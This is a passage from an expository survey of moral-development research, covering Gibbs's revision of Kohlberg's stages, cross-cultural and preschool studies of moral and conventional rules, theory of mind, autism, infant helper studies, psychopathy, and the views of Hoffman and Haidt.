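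Only the reasons a person gives count towards the stage. If the question is about keeping a promise to a friend, "they might do something for you some day" would score at Stage 2, and "friends have to be able to trust each other" at Stage 3. The scorer averages the ratings and multiplies by 100, so scores run from 100 to 400. If a girl gives four answers at Stage 2, two halfway between Stages 2 and 3, and four at Stage 3, her ratings average 2.5. Her score is 250, halfway between the two stages.

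People who take the short form twice get similar scores, with a correlation of about 0.88. Its correlation with Kohlberg's interview is lower, at about 0.69, so the two rank people fairly similarly but would still place many of them differently. Like the interview, and unlike the Defining Issues Test, the short form requires people to give their own reasons, so it can underestimate a child who understands more than she can write.

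Brugman, Beerthuizen and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment Maturity Using the Sociomoral Reflection Measure*, tested a newer "objective" version of the measure on 1,583 Dutch adolescents and adults. They found that the reasoning items all measured a single dimension, and that the test worked the same way across ages, sexes and levels of education. This partly supports Piaget's idea of an organised whole, since people who reason more maturely about promises evidently tend to reason more maturely about life or property too. But it doesn't show that there are stages, because a single dimension can be continuous, as height is.

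### The evidence from other countries

In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies that had used Kohlberg's interview in 27 countries, and concluded that only the first four stages appear almost everywhere. Snarey and Samuelson name India, Japan and Taiwan among the societies where principled reasoning also appears, so it isn't limited to the West.

They also point out that it takes more varied forms outside the groups Kohlberg studied most. People in some cultures appeal to genuine ethical principles that his scoring manual doesn't contain. A scorer with no category for such an answer may put it at Stage 3 or 4, which makes Stage 5 look rarer than it is. Gibbs can accept all of this, because people reflecting on different traditions would be expected to arrive at different philosophies. The variety is harder to reconcile with a single structure that everyone reaches by the same route.

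Gibbs, Basinger, Rebecca Grime and Snarey published a second review in 2007, covering 75 studies in 23 countries that all used the short form of Gibbs's measure. Scores generally rose from around Stage 2 in late childhood to around Stage 3 in adolescence, and people in most places rated the same basic values as important. The reviewers concluded that Kohlberg had been right in principle that basic moral development is universal.

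This large body of evidence from 23 countries supports Gibbs's distinction between immature and mature judgment. It can't show whether he was right to remove Stage 5, because the measure stops at Stage 4 and would score a Stage 5 thinker no higher than a Stage 4 thinker.

In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of Kohlberg's stages by how sophisticated they were. The students were judging other people's reasoning, so the task did not depend on how well they could express their own. Their rankings matched the order that Kohlberg's theory predicts. But people can recognise that one argument is more sophisticated than another without the two belonging to different stages. For example, Gibbs would agree with most readers that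 Kant's account of promises is more sophisticated than a good neighbour's, but that does not show that the two accounts belong to different stages.

### Kohlberg's reply

Kohlberg, Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer answered Gibbs and other critics in a 1983 book. They distinguished hard stages, which fully meet Piaget's conditions, from soft ones. A hard stage is a way of reasoning that people use to solve problems, and each new one transforms and replaces the last. Soft stages describe how people reflect on themselves and the meaning of their lives, as in James Fowler's stages of religious faith. Soft stages also tend to come in order, but they depend more on personality and experience, and a later one need not replace an earlier one.

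The three authors agreed with Gibbs that adults reflect on life in ways that Piaget's model doesn't fit, and they put this reflection among the soft stages. They also accepted that the evidence for Stage 6 was too thin and kept it only as a theoretical end point. But they held that Stage 5 was a hard stage. In their view, a person at Stage 5 uses principles to decide what Heinz should do rather than to theorise about ethics, just as a person at Stage 4 uses the needs of society to decide.

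Some Stage 5 answers fit this description better than others. The person who puts life before property, but would still have the judge punish Heinz lightly, is plainly judging a case. Richard's remark at twenty, that each person is the centre of a world, sounds more like philosophy. Kohlberg scored both kinds of answer at Stage 5, so he and Gibbs could each find examples to support their views.

Kohlberg could also point out that Stage 5 appeared after Stage 4 in the longitudinal study and became more common with age, as a stage theory predicts. But appearing in that order isn't enough to make Stage 5 a stage.

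Commons's model of hierarchical complexity gave Kohlberg's side another argument. If comparing whole systems is a form of thinking above formal operations, then Stage 5 can depend on a cognitive stage of its own, and Piaget's sequence ended too early. *Postformal and Postconventional Reasoning in Educationally Advanced Adults* found that teachers with higher moral reasoning did better on certain aspects of postformal thinking. The study used tests that Gibbs had helped develop, and teachers who scored at Stage 5 on the first questionnaire took a second one to check the result.

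The result gives defenders of Stage 5 some support, but it does little to decide between their view and Gibbs's. The link held only for some aspects of postformal thinking. Gibbs would also expect people who enjoy abstract reflection to do well on both kinds of test, whether or not either test measures a stage. He could grant that a Stage 5 argument is more complex than a Stage 4 one, because a task can be complex without marking a stage that people generally pass through.

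### What the revision gains and what it gives up

Gibbs's revision fits Piaget better, partly because the moral stages now end where Piaget's cognitive stages end. Formal operations no longer have to be divided more and more finely to give Stage 5 a cognitive counterpart. The remaining stages are also the ones with the best evidence. The chapter headings of the 2003 book refer to Piaget's "phases" and Kohlberg's "overhaul" of them. Gibbs himself seems closer to Piaget's 1932 view that a child of ten or twelve could already grasp the ideal of treating others as one would want to be treated.

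Gibbs's revision leaves some difficulties. People still reason at more than one stage, and the claim that Stage 3 needs the beginnings of formal operations is as hard to test as before. Stage 4 is still a problem because it depends so much on the kind of society a person lives in. Dividing the stages into immature and mature reduces this problem, since an adult villager at Stage 3 counts as fully mature.

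Gibbs gives up Kohlberg's claim that development itself leads people towards the best moral principles. Without a step from Stage 4 to Stage 5, psychologists can't say that a person who works out a theory of universal rights has developed further than one who settles for relativism. Gibbs can still call the theory of rights better, but he has to argue for it on philosophical grounds. Giving up Kohlberg's claim may be no loss if Kohlberg was never justified in making it.

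The existential phase is the least developed part of the revision, and Gibbs has added to it over the years. *Moral development and reality* (Gibbs, 2019) is the fourth edition of his book and the latest listed on his Ohio State University page, *Dr. John Gibbs*. It compares Kohlberg with Martin Hoffman, who explained moral development through empathy, and with Jonathan Haidt, who thinks moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions. The main addition is a discussion of the psychologist Paul Bloom's challenge to Hoffman. Gibbs still presents moral development as growth from superficial perception to a deeper understanding, with social perspective-taking at its centre.

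Gibbs also asks whether moments of moral inspiration reflect "a deeper reality". He has explored this question through reports of near-death experiences, and in 2017 he published an article on supposed memories of past lives. The evidence for his four stages comes from interviews and questionnaires, so a reader can accept them regardless of what they believe about death. But these topics show how broad the existential phase can be. Kohlberg defined Stage 5 strictly enough for critics to argue that hardly anyone met the definition, and Gibbs has not offered a comparable test for what belongs in the phase that replaced it.

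## Can children understand morality before they reach the required stage?

Gibbs and Kohlberg disagreed about the highest moral stages, but they described the lowest in much the same way, with four-year-olds judging an act by whatever stands out. Many developmental psychologists now think this underrates young children. If a child who fails the conservation task can still understand why hitting is wrong, some moral understanding develops before the logic and perspective-taking that Kohlberg thought it required.

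### Moral and conventional rules

Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, argued that children learn moral and conventional rules from different experiences. Moral rules, such as not hitting, protect other people's welfare and rights. Conventional rules, such as lying down at naptime, keep a group running smoothly and could easily have been different. When one child hits another, the victim cries, so anyone watching can see why hitting is wrong. Standing up at naptime hurts nobody, so children learn that it is against the rules only from adults' reactions.

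Turiel's approach is called social domain theory because it treats morality, convention and personal matters as separate domains of knowledge that coexist in the same child. In Kohlberg's sequence, people don't separate morality from convention in this way until the postconventional level, when they recognize standards that hold whatever the group says. A preschool child who thought hitting would be wrong even if the rules allowed it would seem to be doing something Kohlberg expected of very few adults.

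To find out whether children think this, researchers describe a familiar misdeed and then change the circumstances. Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012), in *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, did so with 70 middle-class American children, aged between about two and a half and four at the first interview. The children looked at drawings of a child hitting, shoving, teasing or calling someone names, and answered questions about the act. They answered the same questions six months later, and 65 of them did so again after a year. The table shows how often they said the act was wrong, and how often they said it would still be wrong if the circumstances changed.

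| Question | First interview | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Is it OK to do it? | 93% | 98% |
| What if the teacher didn't see? | 80% | 92% |
| What if no one had ever told the child it was wrong? | 87% | 90% |
| What about at home or at another school? | 81% | 87% |
| What if all the teachers got together and said that kids could do it? | 69% | 63% |

The children were about three years and five months old on average, and most of them didn't excuse hitting even when no teacher was looking. This suggests that punishment wasn't their only reason for thinking hitting was wrong.

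The last question comes closest to Kohlberg's idea of Stage 1, because it asks whether an authority can make an act right. It also produced the weakest results. Only 63 percent of the answers still rejected the act once all the teachers had agreed to it, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Rejecting the act also did not become more common with age.

Another problem with the figures is that a child who said "not OK" to every question would get a perfect score without understanding any of them. The test therefore depends on comparing these answers with what the same children say about conventions, such as wearing pyjamas to daycare. Killen and Smetana review many such comparisons in *Origins and Development of Morality* and report that children begin to separate the two kinds of rule at about three, and do it more reliably by four. Children are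 more likely to say that a moral violation would be wrong in other places, and wrong without any rule or authority against it, than to say the same of a conventional one. Both reviewers work within social domain theory, but the result has appeared in a wide range of countries. For example, four- and six-year-olds from poorer families in Hong Kong gave the same pattern of answers, and justified their moral judgments by the harm or unfairness to others.

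Children might also have memorised that hitting is bad and standing up is only naughty. In 1985 Smetana tested this by asking three-year-olds about acts with made-up names, which they could not have heard of before. When she described an act as wrong everywhere and as hurting someone, the children answered the way they did about hitting. When she said that adults prohibited it in one place and that it did no harm, they treated it as a breach of convention. They were applying a general idea to a new case, although her descriptions helped them a good deal.

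Children thought it was worse to push another child off a swing than to jump off one on purpose, even when the child who jumped was hurt more, so they were not just reacting to how bad the result was.

### What an understanding of other minds adds

Kohlberg and Selman held that perspective-taking has to develop before the moral judgment that uses it. Many of the three-year-olds in these studies were probably too young to pass the false-belief task, yet they condemned hitting. They may need to understand false beliefs to judge misdeeds whose outcome differs from what the person intended.

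Melanie Killen and colleagues tested this in 2011 by telling 162 children, aged about three and a half, five and a half, and seven and a half, a story about a child who throws away something that another child wanted, without knowing what it is. The children also took a standard false-belief task and judged an ordinary moral transgression. All the age groups thought the ordinary transgression was wrong. But children who failed the false-belief task were more likely to think that the child in the story had meant harm, and they gave moral reasons for blaming him. In a second experiment, with 46 children, those who failed the task also found it more acceptable to punish him.

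These children had the moral idea they needed, but they misunderstood what the boy knew and judged him on that basis. If he had thrown the object away to upset its owner, their verdict and their reason would both have been correct. Even children who passed the standard task did not completely understand the accident until about seven. Keeping track of a mistaken belief is presumably harder when somebody has also lost something.

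In a 1998 study, Cecilia Wainryb and Sherrie Ford found the same dependence in a more complicated case. They described people who gave girls a bigger snack than boys because they believed that girls need more food, and others who did so because they believed it was all right to be nicer to girls. Three-year-olds condemned both. Five- and seven-year-olds were more tolerant of the people who were mistaken about food. An older child who accepts the unequal snack is still as concerned with fairness, since equal portions would be unfair if girls did need more food.

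Children's understanding of other minds may help explain their answers about teachers. Smetana and colleagues gave their 70 children five theory-of-mind tasks at each interview, and those who did better were more likely, six months later, to say that teachers could change a moral rule. Perhaps these children assumed that if all the teachers agreed on something, they must have had a reason. If so, some of the answers that look most like Stage 1 came from children with a more advanced understanding of other minds. Children who understood other minds better at the first interview also recommended less punishment at the second.

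Moral judgment also seemed to influence theory of mind. Over both six-month intervals, children who had thought that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher didn't see it did better on the later theory-of-mind tasks, after allowing for age and earlier scores. Smetana and her colleagues suggest that quarrels make children want to know why people behave as they do, and that adults encourage this by asking "Why did you hit him?" Other researchers had found that children whose parents disciplined them by pointing out the victim's feelings were better at understanding false beliefs.

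The evidence for this is fairly weak. The sample was small, some links appeared over only one of the two intervals, and one changed direction between them. But if moral experience helps children understand minds, and understanding minds also helps them understand morality, then Kohlberg's view that one ability must develop before the other is too simple, at least at this age. Piaget's idea that both develop from the same interactions with other children fits better.

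Kohlberg defined his stages by the reasons people give for their moral judgments, so the best test of his claim would measure reasons too. In *Theory of mind and emotion understanding predict moral development in early childhood*, Lane, Wellman and colleagues (2010) followed 128 children from about age three and a half to five and a half. At the later age, the children heard three stories in which a character could help someone else only by giving up something of their own. The researchers asked what the character should do and why, then asked for a reason to do the opposite.

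Children chose to help 77 percent of the time. The only predictor of how often they helped was inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. The researchers measured it with games such as Simon Says. Neither theory of mind nor understanding of emotion predicted how often children helped.

The reasons children gave, however, were weakly linked to how well they understood other people's minds. Children who had understood false beliefs better at three and a half were more likely, two years later, to mention other people's feelings, as in "because he is sad". Those who, at five and a half, could tell the emotion a person shows from the one they feel were more likely to mention approval, trust or advice. They said, for example, that a boy should help because he "wants to make his dad proud" or because his friends were counting on him. Each ability accounted for roughly 4 to 6 percent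 of the variation in how often children gave the related kind of reason.

The children's reasons also fit poorly with Kohlberg's theory. At five and six, some children said that a friend might help in return, which sounds like Stage 2, and others worried about disappointing people who relied on them, which sounds like Stage 3. Lane and colleagues thought the children's appeals to authority resembled Kohlberg's conventional level, because they rarely mentioned punishment. An interviewer trained by Kohlberg would have questioned the children further before scoring "his dad would like it" at Stage 3. Still, if even a few of the children meant and understood what they said, they were reasoning this way several years before formal operations begin.

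In 2010, Haruto Takagishi and colleagues asked preschoolers to divide something between themselves and another child. Those who passed a false-belief task proposed fairer divisions, but more than a third of those who failed also made fair offers. If this simple kind of fairness required an understanding of false beliefs, children who failed the task should rarely, if ever, have made fair offers. But a child can offer half out of habit, so a fair offer may not show an understanding of fairness.

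### Autistic children

Autism allows a stronger test, because many autistic children develop theory of mind much later than usual, and some still fail false-belief tasks when they are old enough to answer questions about rules quite well. If distinguishing moral rules from conventional ones depended on understanding beliefs, these children should see little difference between hitting somebody and talking out of turn.

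*Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* cites four studies to support the view that autistic children and adults largely distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking out of turn. In *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, Margoni and Surian (2016) accept this finding but doubt that it shows as much as it seems to. Hitting has a victim and talking out of turn does not, so a person could tell them apart by looking only at the consequences.

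This doubt also applies to the preschool studies, including the one with made-up names, in which Smetana told the children which acts hurt people. To separate the two kinds of rule, a child needs to notice harm and treat it as a reason that doesn't depend on authority. That is more than Kohlberg thought children could do at Stage 1, but it doesn't require them to consider what anybody intended.

Consequences are a poor guide for judging accidents and failed attempts. Moran (2011) compared adults who had high-functioning autism with non-autistic adults. The non-autistic group judged accidental harm less wrong than a failed attempt to harm. The autistic group did not reliably distinguish the two, and appeared to give too little weight to the innocent intention behind an accident. These adults presumably knew a full set of moral rules, yet their difficulty resembles that of the children who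 blamed the accidental transgressor.

Results among autistic children vary. A summary in *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* describes a study that used a second-order false-belief task, which asks what one person thinks another person believes. Autistic children did worse on the task than other children, but could still recognise an immoral intention in a story. The autistic children who completely failed the task judged rule-breaking more rigidly than those who did better. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that autistic and neurotypical children evaluated transgressions similarly, but that autistic children were more likely to recommend punishment for minor ones. It disputes the idea that autistic people have limited moral agency. Children who fail a false-belief task seem to make some judgments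 more harshly or less flexibly, but most of their other judgments seem little affected.

### Infants and helpers

Some psychologists have looked for the beginnings of moral judgment in infants who cannot yet talk. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a puppet trying to climb a hill. In some scenes a Helper pushed it up the hill, and in others a Hinderer pushed it down. When the researchers offered the infants the Helper and the Hinderer, most reached for the Helper. Infants also preferred the Helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the Hinderer. The researchers concluded that the ability to evaluate others by how they treat third parties is innate.

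If they were right, a form of social evaluation appears in the middle of Piaget's sensorimotor stage, years before children understand conservation or false beliefs. But *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* suggests that the infants might have been responding to conspicuous events in the original videos that had nothing to do with helping. For example, the Climber bounced after reaching the top, so infants may have liked whichever character they associated with bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* by testing bouncing against a social cue, whether the Climber looked towards the top of the hill as if trying to reach it. She found that this gaze drove the preference.

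Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a related experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, in which a puppet tries to open a box. In the original, 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helpful puppet, but in both new attempts, infants' choices did not differ reliably from chance. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

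*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the largest test of the 2007 experiment. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents followed the same procedure, registered in advance, and analysed data from 567 infants between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49 percent of the infants who saw the Climber preferred the Helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an object with no face or goals, and about 56 percent of infants preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The preference for the Helper may be weaker than the 2007 experiment suggested, develop later, or not exist, so that experiment is no longer a safe basis for arguments about early morality.

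Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, this would show little about whether they understand morality. An infant may like a helpful puppet the way it likes a smiling face, without thinking that the other puppet should have behaved differently. Killen and Smetana similarly argue that moral judgment involves obligation, and that much of the infant research tests only whether babies are drawn to certain characters.

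The evidence from slightly older children is better. By fourteen months, toddlers show concern when an adult pretends to have hurt herself. At three, children who watch one puppet destroy another's picture protest and tell on the culprit. Although they have lost nothing themselves, their protest implies that the puppet did something it shouldn't have.

### Recognising a wrong and justifying the judgment

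A defender of Kohlberg can accept most of these findings. The preschool interviews are about hitting and teasing, where one child is hurt and nobody has a competing claim. In the Heinz dilemma, somebody loses whatever Heinz does, so a person has to choose between the druggist's claim and the wife's and defend the choice. A child can recognise that an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and can do both without being able to weigh one wrong against another. Kohlberg's limits apply to how people justify a judgment, so a three-year-old who merely knows that hitting is wrong doesn't exceed them.

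Several results support this distinction. In Lane's study, children's understanding of other minds was related to the reasons they gave but not to their choices. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues asked preschoolers to divide a large and a small cookie between two characters, one who had worked hard to bake them and one who had been lazy. Many four-year-olds gave the large cookie to the hard worker, but few mentioned the work when they explained why. One child explained, "She has a bigger mouth." That child would seem to understand merit if we scored her choice, but not if we scored only her reason.

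The reply defends less of the theory than it seems to. Kohlberg described how young children think as well as what they can't yet do, and most of the children in the interviews about hitting did not reason the way he thought children do at Stage 1. Social domain theory may explain why Kohlberg got a different impression. The Heinz dilemma involves a law, a shop and the police as well as a dying woman, so it mixes convention with morality. A child who answers "thieves go to jail" may be responding to the part of the story she knows best. If Kohlberg had asked her about a child being pushed off a swing, she might have talked about that child rather than about punishment.

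Turiel's supporters also object that interviews measure verbal skill, which especially disadvantages preschool children. The child who gave the baker a bigger cookie may have had the idea of merit but lacked the words to explain it.

This objection has some merit, but it can't explain all the results. Lane and her colleagues controlled for the children's IQ, measured partly with a vocabulary test, and still found the main links between understanding minds and moral reasons. *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity*, a study of 130 Chinese four- and five-year-olds, also found a connection after controlling for verbal intelligence. If moral reasons only measured how well children talk, these links should have disappeared.

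Demands other than talking could also hide what a child understands. In Piaget's stories about the cups, a child who cares about both intention and damage has to hold back her reaction to fifteen broken cups to consider what the boy meant to do. When researchers make the intention explicit and don't set it against the outcome, even three-year-olds take it into account. In *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, Margoni and Surian (2016) argue that preschoolers' moral competence is continuous with that of older children. They think preschoolers judge by outcomes because they are still poor at executive function, the control of attention and impulses.

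According to Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), Kohlberg and Piaget saw the shift from outcomes to intentions as a reorganisation of moral concepts, with the later concept fully replacing the earlier one. If children had the later concept all along and only gained the control to use it, the shift would not be a change of stage. Margoni and Surian's case for this rests partly on studies that seem to show infants taking intentions into account. The replication failures are a reason for caution about evidence from infants' choices, but the findings with three-year-olds support their case independently of the infant studies.

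### Which kinds of understanding come early

The least demanding tests show that by age three or four, most children understand fairly well that hurting someone is wrong even if nobody has forbidden it. They can apply this idea to acts they have never heard of. Young children also favour equal shares. In one study, children aged three and a half to six sided with a classmate who wanted to divide things equally with another class, although the rest of their group wanted to keep more. The children resolved a conflict between equality and group loyalty and gave equality as their reason, though they could have done so without considering loyalty.

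Children take longer to understand negligence and conflicts in which both considerations deserve some weight. Between three and six, they often say that somebody was careless even when the story describes him as careful, and until middle childhood they have trouble combining intentions, carelessness and consequences. They are also late to understand cases in which a person's beliefs don't match the facts, as with the accidental transgressor.

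Children's accounts of their own quarrels suggest that some of this development continues through adolescence. Wainryb and her colleagues asked children from preschool age to sixteen to describe a time when they hurt another child and a time when another child hurt them. The children mostly talked about the harm and their own feelings when they had been the victim, but the older ones increasingly described both sides when they had been the perpetrator. References to what people believed or intended became more common from age five, but even at sixteen only half of the accounts included any. In another study, of real incidents at a preschool, children rated offences as more serious when they were the victims than when they had committed them.

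A preschool child may know that hitting is wrong and apply this firmly to everyone else, yet find it much harder to apply to herself during a quarrel. Kohlberg's six-year-old son seems to have had the same difficulty with stealing. Kohlberg thought that relating one's own claim to another person's in a single judgment required new forms of logic, and the preschool studies don't show that children can do it without them. They do show that he was mistaken about where children start. Children can be concerned for a victim before they have outgrown obedience and self-interest, and well before they can work out what that concern requires of them when claims conflict.

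## What does moral understanding need besides cognitive ability?

Kohlberg claimed that cognitive development is necessary but not sufficient for moral development. This allows for someone like the druggist in his dilemma, who may understand perfectly well how desperate Heinz is. That understanding might persuade him to lower the price, but he could also infer from it that he can hold out for more.

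A person with all the logic and perspective-taking that a moral stage requires may still fail to judge that an act is unfair, to care that it is, or to act on that concern. The druggist in the Heinz dilemma might not think he is treating Heinz unfairly, or he might think so and not mind. He might also mind but still refuse to sell the drug, because he wants the money or tells himself that Heinz should have saved more.

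### Using perspective-taking to deceive

A swindler imagines his victim's position to predict what she will do. If she is suspicious, he must also work out what she thinks of him. He then returns to his own position to decide what he wants. Ideal role-taking would require him to ask whether he could accept the swindle if he were in her place, but he can predict people very well without ever asking this.

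Psychopathy looks like the obvious example. It is a set of personality traits that includes low empathy, impulsiveness and a readiness to manipulate and exploit others. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that it affects 1 to 4.5 percent of adults but 10 to 35 percent of prisoners. Clinicians usually assess it with a rating scale called the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, while many researchers use questionnaires that treat it as a matter of degree.

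Song and colleagues combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits did worse on theory-of-mind tasks, both those about beliefs and those about emotions. The link was stronger for interpersonal and emotional traits, such as manipulativeness and callousness, than for impulsive and antisocial ones. Some theorists have held instead that psychopathic people are good at working out what others think but don't share their feelings.

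The people most inclined to manipulate others seem, on average, to be worse at understanding them. Perspective-taking can still help with manipulation, since a swindler needs only enough of it to fool his victim. But psychopathy is a less clear test of Kohlberg's claim, because some psychopathic people may lack part of the ability he thought was necessary.

### Can psychopathic people tell right from wrong?

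In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopathic offenders separate moral rules from conventional ones, using the task that Turiel's followers use with children. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample did not reliably do so. One explanation is that they don't empathise with victims, so they can't see suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say.

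Blair's psychopaths tended to say that every act would be wrong even if an authority permitted it. This mistake was unexpected, because someone who sees no special reason against hitting should treat it as a mere convention. The psychopaths may have misunderstood conventions, or, as prisoners, they may have wanted to look reformed to improve their chances of release.

*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), by Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, tried to remove that incentive. The researchers made 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy choose between the two categories, so condemning everything was no longer a safe answer. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. This doesn't prove that psychopathic offenders understand the distinction as other people do. But the later study was larger and dealt with the most obvious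 flaw in Blair's, so his result is weak support for the idea that psychopathic offenders lack moral knowledge.

Other measures suggest a small difference at most. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants, leaving out the moral and conventional task. Some studies used Kohlbergian measures, and others used sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five people. The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in moral judgment.

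Even that estimate may be too high. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for five as a sign of atypical judgment. Many utilitarians would make the same choice on principle, so part of the correlation may not reflect a failure to understand morality.

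The results for Kohlbergian measures depended on the test. People who were more psychopathic gave less weight to postconventional considerations on the Defining Issues Test, with a correlation of -0.22 across five samples. But the average correlation for all Kohlbergian measures was only 0.10 and could have been due to chance. In a 1977 study, psychopathic participants scored higher than others on Kohlberg's own interview.

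### Knowing and caring

Perhaps psychopathic people mostly know what is wrong but don't care. Maaike Cima and colleagues concluded this in 2010 after finding that psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did. In a later experiment, reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students said whether the act in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable.

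This fits the idea that the traits affect concern or action but not judgment. However, the students were only imagining what they would do. They may also have taken "acceptable" to mean acceptable to most people. If so, the first question measured their knowledge of other people's morality, and the second came closer to measuring their own.

*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tested whether psychopathy affects people's knowledge of social standards or their own standards. Some American participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only knowledge of social standards, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. If it affected only people's own standards, it should have been related only to the personal answers. The results suggested that it affects both.

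Standard dilemmas may also miss the importance of feeling for the victim. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without such feeling. The study therefore asked separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, and found that psychopathy affected some of these judgments. This suggests that a lack of concern may sometimes impair moral judgment. For example, someone who is unmoved by other people's fear may not see that frightening them needs justification.

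The claim that psychopathic people lack empathy is also uncertain. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* discusses a review of 66 studies that assessed people with the Psychopathy Checklist. The reviewers found little evidence that people with high scores differ in their capacity for empathy. Of 1,672 results, only about 11 percent were statistically significant. Counting significant results can hide a small but real difference, and the reviewers couldn't calculate an average effect because so many studies hadn't reported their figures properly. Still, psychopathy isn't a settled case of intact moral knowledge without empathy, because researchers disagree about whether the knowledge is intact and whether empathy is missing.

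### Hoffman on empathy

The American psychologist Martin Hoffman gave the most detailed account of how concern for others might develop. He defined empathy as a feeling that suits another person's situation better than one's own. Its earliest form needs hardly any understanding, since newborns cry when they hear another baby cry. Towards the end of the first year, a child who sees another child fall may look for comfort herself, as though she were the one hurt.

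In her second year, a child tries to help someone who is upset, but she offers what would comfort herself. She may fetch her own mother for a crying friend whose mother is standing nearby. Later she realises that her friend's feelings and needs can differ from her own. By late childhood she can also feel for people because of the lives they lead, and may pity someone who is poor or chronically ill even when that person seems cheerful at the moment.

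In Hoffman's account, perspective-taking shapes a child's concern for others but doesn't produce it. The child uses it to work out who is suffering and what would help, while her own distress at the suffering gives her a reason to act. If she caused the harm, her distress can turn into guilt. Hoffman thought parents encourage this guilt when they point out how the other child feels.

Hoffman also recognised that empathy is unreliable. People feel more for their family, their friends and whoever is in front of them than for distant strangers, and someone who finds another person's pain unbearable may walk away instead of helping. Hoffman therefore thought that empathy needs moral principles to make it more consistent. In the Heinz dilemma, most people will immediately feel for the dying wife, but they need an idea of fairness to consider future patients, who do not appear in the story.

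### Gibbs on justice and empathy

Hoffman's theory suggests that empathy provides a motive and justice guides it. Gibbs thinks justice is also a motive in its own right. A child who understands conservation thinks the two glasses must hold the same amount, rather than just predicting that they do. If the experimenter secretly removed some water, the child would feel something was wrong and want an explanation. Gibbs argues that, similarly, people who understand reciprocity see unfairness as an imbalance and want to correct it.

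The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view among moral development researchers, who hold that understanding itself can motivate people to act on principle and that moral emotions work alongside it.

Gibbs's position explains some cases better than empathy alone does. A person may feel no sympathy for the druggist but still think that Heinz should pay him back one day. In other cases empathy matters more, as when somebody helps an injured stranger she owes nothing. Usually fairness and empathy operate together, which makes it hard to show that either can motivate people by itself.

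If understanding fairness is enough to motivate people, those who understand it but feel little empathy should still care about it. Research on psychopathy offers a test of this, but the results here are inconclusive. In a second analysis, covering six studies, Marshall and colleagues looked at which considerations people regard as relevant when they judge an act. More psychopathic people gave less weight to both harm (correlation -0.26) and fairness (correlation -0.17). Hoffman could say that concern for fairness declines because it depends on empathy. Gibbs could reply that it declines less than concern for harm, or that these people's grasp of fairness is shallower than it looks. The difference between the two correlations is too small to support either of them.

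### Haidt's challenge

Gibbs and Hoffman both assume that understanding helps to produce moral judgments. Jonathan Haidt, an American social psychologist, argued in 2001 that it usually comes after the judgment. In his social intuitionist model, a person who hears about an act quickly feels that it is right or wrong, then looks for reasons to defend that judgment, mostly to other people. Other people's arguments can change her intuitions, but she seldom changes them by reasoning on her own.

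Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed by it. Most people say immediately that this was wrong. They may mention birth defects or emotional damage, and when the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, many drop the reason but still say it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. If moral judgment generally works this way, Kohlberg's stages describe how people argue for conclusions they have already reached.

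Kohlberg's defenders can accept part of Haidt's model, since Kohlberg scored people's reasons and not their conclusions. But Kohlberg also believed that people's reasons affect what they judge to be right, and Haidt's model gives reasons very little influence on judgment.

Quick moral judgments can still depend on earlier development. An eight-year-old immediately says that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, but only because she understands something that a four-year-old doesn't. Younger and older children can be equally quick to say whether John or Henry was naughtier in Piaget's stories, yet disagree. A theory of intuition has to explain why intuitions change with age, and a growing understanding of other people's intentions is a plausible reason.

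Dumbfounding also looks less general because it is produced by a kind of story with no competing claims to weigh. The brother and sister want the same thing, and nobody else is involved. The Heinz dilemma leaves much more to reason about. Some participants may also not believe the story's claim that the siblings will come to no harm.

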